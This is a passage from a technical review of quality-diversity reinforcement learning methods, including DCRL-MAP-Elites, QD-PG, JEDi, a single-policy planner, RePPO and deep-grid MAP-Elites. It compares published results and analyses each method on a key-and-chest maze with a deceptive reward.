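Those records aren't much use until some policy opens the chest with the key. Before that, every recorded walk with the key ends in either nothing or a chest already opened for 1, so the critic can't learn that the key is valuable, and its gradients push policies straight to the chest. After a single success, with γ = 0.99, the critic can learn that the first of the ten steps from W5 to the chest is worth about 9.1, and its gradients can use this to improve any policy in the archive. The critic must also be able to tell whether the agent holds the key. Nilsson and Cully's setting assumes that each observation fully determines the robot's state, so the method would break if the agent couldn't observe whether it holds the key, even if the descriptor recorded it.

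The gradients can also work against diversity. In *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Faldor, Chalumeau and colleagues (2024) note that reinforcement learning converges on one way of behaving, and that gradient mutations stop being useful when that behaviour doesn't lead to good policies of other kinds. They give the critic a target descriptor as an extra input. The critic then estimates the return of a policy that also achieves that descriptor, so a gradient step can improve a policy while keeping it in its cell. The matching actor also takes a target descriptor as input, and they turn it into policies for the archive. On seven locomotion tasks, their algorithm DCRL-MAP-Elites matched or beat five other quality-diversity algorithms on both coverage and QD-score.

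This would make matters worse in the plus-shaped maze. For a key-fetcher that stops on W4, the gradient points towards policies that also finish there but earn a higher return, and those policies open the chest first. The mutated policy would still finish on W4, but without the key.

Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2025) removed the central critic, because a single critic that every policy depends on makes it hard to spread the work over many parallel simulations. Their method, ASCII-ME, uses the rewards recorded at each time step to work out how a policy's actions should change, then uses policy gradients to turn those changes into new weights. The search is much faster, with competitive coverage and QD-scores. Its best return was weaker on a task where a four-legged robot runs in one direction, so it is less useful for finding a single fast runner than for building a whole archive.

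In all these variants, any push towards new behaviour comes from random changes or from the descriptor input. Pierrot and colleagues gave QD-PG a separate gradient for it. At each time step, the robot earns a diversity reward equal to the summed distance between its current position and the nearest positions on record from earlier episodes. One critic learns this reward and another learns the task reward. Each new policy follows one critic or the other, at random, and then competes for a cell by the usual rule. Pierrot and colleagues tested what each part contributes, with five runs per version:

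| Version of QD-PG | Point-maze return | Ant-trap return |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and diversity gradients, applied separately | −24 | 1,540 |
| One gradient for the sum of the two rewards | −24 | 1,013 |
| Diversity gradient only | −36 | 1,014 |
| Quality gradient only | −128 | 1,139 |

The version in the bottom row had an archive of final positions, the descriptor that had worked in many earlier mazes, but it did no better than TD3 (−129 and 1,131). An archive can keep unusual policies only if the mutations produce some, and here the mutations all followed the same misleading reward. Diversity alone was nearly enough in point-maze, because getting out is the whole task. In ant-trap the robot must get round the trap and also run fast, and only the version with separate gradients did both.

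Pierrot and colleagues suspect that the summed version fails in ant-trap because the two gradients cancel out, with reward pointing into the trap and novelty pointing around it. They write that the summed version solved ant-maze with more steps, but in their results it stops 33 units from the goal, short of the last wall.

The diversity gradient needs a quantity that the program can measure at every step and that tracks the descriptor. If the descriptor is final position, the current position works. Researchers who tried the foot-contact descriptors of ordinary walking tasks found it hard to define such a quantity, and suggested keeping random changes alongside the gradients.

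If position were that quantity, the gradient would favour policies that reached W5 while few others had been there, so it would produce policies that fetch the key. The archive would then reject most of them. If the designer also recorded the key at each step, standing on E3 with the key would count as new, and the gradient would push the agent along the rest of the route. The cells would still have to record the task state for policies that complete only part of the route to survive.

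### Learning which behaviours to pursue

JEDi, a baseline in the 2025 experiments on learned descriptors, uses return to decide where to look. Templier, Grillotti and colleagues (2024), in *Quality with Just Enough Diversity in Evolutionary Policy Search*, designed it for users who want one good policy and see no point in improving every cell. It works in rounds:

1. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and its uncertainty, to the best return found in each cell. Cells with more evaluations count as more certain.
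2. Pick target behaviours at random from those that offer the best tradeoffs between high predicted return and high uncertainty.
3. For each target, start an evolution strategy from the stored policy closest to it.
4. Run that strategy for many generations, scoring each policy by w × (closeness to the target) + (1 − w) × return, with both parts scaled from 0 to 1.
5. Add every policy tested along the way to an ordinary MAP-Elites archive.

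The higher w is, the more the strategy favours reaching the target over increasing return. One version lowers w from 0.8 to 0 during the run, so the user does not have to tune it.

The maze tests used Kheperax, with the robot's final position as the descriptor. A robot that reaches the target within the 250-step limit gets a return of minus the number of steps it took. Any other robot gets −250 minus a penalty for its distance from the target, so a return above −250 means the robot solved the maze. Quad B joins four copies of maze B, only one of which contains a target. The table gives the median across runs of each method's best return, with at least ten runs for nearly every method. The JEDi results are for the version that lowers w.

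| Maze | Evolution strategy with restarts | MAP-Elites | CMA-ME | CMA-MAE | PGA-ME | JEDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −280 | −136 | −138 | −125 | −150 | −117 |
| B | −320 | −202 | −190 | −182 | −207 | −176 |
| C | −262 | −206 | −236 | −167 | −211 | −186 |
| Quad B | −319 | −210 | −219 | −196 | −213 | −189 |

The evolution strategy never got past the walls, even with restarts, while every method with an archive usually did. MAP-Elites found the target sooner than JEDi in all four mazes, but its robots then barely got faster, while JEDi's kept improving. JEDi's lead over MAP-Elites is clear on maze B and Quad B, but could be chance on A and C. CMA-MAE did better than CMA-ME on every maze, so a slowly rising threshold helped even under a deceptive reward, although Templier and colleagues had picked the best of several values for the parameter a.

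JEDi's results are mixed. When Coiffard and colleagues ran it on a Kheperax maze a year later, its median run didn't reach the goal, whereas MAP-Elites did. A possible reason, given by Templier and colleagues, is that the evolution strategy can get stuck when the target behaviour is on the other side of a wall, because closeness to a target is itself a deceptive score. On the hardest maze, C, picking targets uniformly also did well, perhaps because the Gaussian process tends to choose targets too far from anything the search has reached.

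In another test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze. JEDi and the plain evolution strategy both beat MAP-Elites easily, because their robots learned to jump over the wall. JEDi did best with w = 0, which ignores the target and follows return alone. So the reward was no longer deceptive once a robot could jump.

JEDi can't compensate for a descriptor that leaves out the key, because it learns from that descriptor. Once chest-first policies have filled all 21 squares, the best return is 1 everywhere, so the returns give the model no basis for choosing between squares. JEDi also starts each evolution strategy from a stored elite, and none of the elites has fetched the key before reaching the chest. If the descriptor included task state, the cells for holding the key with the chest still closed would all show a return of 0. The model would then predict low returns for those cells, and only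 its uncertainty would direct the search to them.

### One policy and a planner

Several of these methods are evaluated by how much of a floor their policies can reach. Batra, Tjanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity for Robot Learning*, showed that covering the floor doesn't require a collection of policies. They used PPO to train a single network to walk a four-legged robot to any nearby point, given the direction and distance as extra inputs. They treated the archive grid as a road map, with each cell linked to its eight neighbours, and used Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest paths across it.

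The planner isn't given the positions of the walls. From each cell the robot has reached, the planner has it try to walk to each neighbouring cell, and adds that cell to the map only if the robot gets there in time. Go-Explore similarly stores what it has reached and continues from there. A grid of 40 by 40 cells requires at most about 12,300 of these short walks.

Batra and colleagues then tested every method's policies 50 times in an ant-trap with the trap moved closer to the start, and in a three-dimensional version of Lehman and Stanley's hard maze. The error is the average distance between where a robot should have ended up and where it did. DCG-ME is the predecessor of DCRL-MAP-Elites.

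| Method | Ant-trap coverage | Ant-trap error | Ant-maze coverage | Ant-maze error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy and planner | 43% | 0.39 | 54% | 0.52 |
| DCG-ME | 39% | 3.54 | 46% | 5.98 |
| QD-PG | 24% | 14.45 | 42% | 6.37 |
| PGA-ME | 22% | 14.72 | 33% | 7.52 |

The single policy covered more than any archive and was far more reliable. Its best return was slightly higher than the archives' in the trap and slightly lower in the maze, where DCG-ME also had the highest QD-score. Training took 6 minutes and planning took another 30 per task, while DCG-ME took 15 hours for the maze on a different graphics card. There were only five runs for the trap and three for the maze, but the differences in error are too large for that to matter much.

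High coverage on such a benchmark therefore shows that a method can find its way across a floor, but it is weak evidence that the method can discover different kinds of behaviour, since one walking skill and a map cover the floor better. The result doesn't carry over to every descriptor. The planner works because neighbouring cells are usually a short walk apart, and nobody has an equally simple map for ways of walking, where the descriptor is how long each foot touches the ground. Batra and colleagues leave this question open and say they don't want to replace quality-diversity search with classical planners.

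When the maze changes, the planner only has to plan again, whereas an archive holds policies fitted to the old walls. An archive does adapt well when the goal moves and the walls stay the same. Pierrot and colleagues placed 100 goals at random in ant-maze and tried only 20 stored policies for each. The best of the 20 came within about 10 units of the goal on average, which is roughly their standard for solving the maze.

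In the plus-shaped maze, a planner that maps only squares would reach all 21 of them without taking the key into account. Adding the task state to the map fixes this with little computation. The 81 combinations of square and status have only 157 possible moves between neighbours to try, and the shortest route to the chest opened with the key is the correct 15-move plan. MAP-Elites could use the smaller version with 60 combinations, but it isn't enough for a shortest-path planner, because it has only one entry for standing at the open chest and the planner would keep the five-move route that skips the key.

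### Policies that repel one another

Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, do without cells. Their method, RePPO, trains a small population, 32 policies in the robot experiments, with PPO, and pushes policies apart when they behave alike. It builds on the soft QD-score and aims to maximise

S = (sum of all returns) − (sum over all pairs of √(fᵢ fⱼ) · exp(−dᵢⱼ² / ℓ²))

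where fᵢ and fⱼ are the returns of two policies, dᵢⱼ is the distance between their descriptors, and ℓ sets how far the repulsion reaches. Two policies that both earn 100 and behave identically give S = 200 − 100 = 100, no more than one of them alone. At a distance of ℓ they give 163, and at 2ℓ they give 198.

If the descriptor adds up some signal over the steps of an episode, such as whether a foot is on the ground, the push for diversity becomes an ordinary reward. Each policy receives its task reward plus a bonus or penalty for each signal, depending on where its neighbours are. The program recalculates these bonuses and penalties after every round of training.

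Following the formula exactly can punish weak policies for improving. For example, if one policy earns 16 and an identical one earns 100, the penalty is √1,600 = 40 and S is 76. If the weak policy drops to 9, the penalty falls to 30 and S rises to 79. Hedayatian and colleagues saw training break down when this happened, so RePPO always gives the task reward its full weight. A policy with a low return can then still improve, as a stepping stone must.

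On four simulated walking robots, RePPO had the best combined score for quality and variety, though DCRL-MAP-Elites equalled it on HalfCheetah. The score is average return times the effective number of distinct behaviours. It counts only policies that earn at least 10 per cent of the best return on the task (25 per cent on Ant), so an archive gains nothing from poor policies that might lead to better ones. For users who want one policy, a more relevant comparison is with 32 separate PPO runs on the same total budget. RePPO's best policy came close to the best of those runs and beat nearly every archive method. In the Atari game Seaquest, every separately trained policy patrolled near the sea floor, but repulsion pushed some of RePPO's policies up. In four of five runs, the best of these stayed just below the surface and outscored all the separately trained ones. The same method made groups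 of language models solve mathematics problems in more varied styles, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

Policies in this population don't replace one another, so a key-fetcher would not be deleted. Its own training could still turn it into a chest-first policy, since going to the chest first gives a reward of 1 and holding the key gives none. Whether repulsion prevents this depends on the signals. A sum over steps doesn't preserve their order, so time spent in the west arm and time spent in the east arm can be the same for "key, then chest" and "chest, then key". Time spent holding the key while the chest is closed would distinguish them. One of the Atari descriptors, for Ms. Pac-Man, captures the order in which the player clears the maze, but the experiment doesn't test a reward that depends on that order. Hedayatian and colleagues say that RePPO diversifies only what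 its descriptors measure, and that archives remain better for covering a whole space.

### Several policies in one cell

Improving return faster within a cell doesn't bring back a policy that the cell has discarded. CMA-ME, PGA-ME, QD-PG, DCRL-MAP-Elites and JEDi all keep one policy per cell and replace it only with a better one. CMA-MAE can end up with two, but the policy kept alongside the current occupant is always the one with the highest return so far. Among the methods discussed earlier, the 2016 variant with two policies per cell gave a lower-return policy some chance of staying.

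*Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) lets each cell hold many policies and accept every newcomer, whatever its return. When the cell is full, the newcomer replaces a random occupant. This is meant to deal with noise. A policy that got into a cell through one lucky episode tends to produce offspring that land elsewhere, while a reliable policy refills its own cell with near copies and gradually takes it over.

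This grid would admit the key-fetcher to W4 but would not keep it for long. Suppose each of the 21 cells holds 50 policies, 1,050 in all, and new policies arrive evenly across the cells. Each evaluation would have a 1 in 1,050 chance of overwriting the key-fetcher. If the algorithm picked parents without regard to return, each evaluation would also have a 1 in 1,050 chance of copying it. So the key-fetcher would leave one copy on average before it disappeared, and with a success rate of 1 in 100, that copy would rarely be a step nearer the chest. Any preference for high-return parents within a cell would further reduce the key-fetcher's chance of being copied, in favour of the chest-first policies.

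Keeping the 50 best policies by return would be no safer, because chest-first policies could fill all 50 places. Reserving some places for policies that hold the key while the chest is still closed would work, but that amounts to adding the task state to the descriptor.
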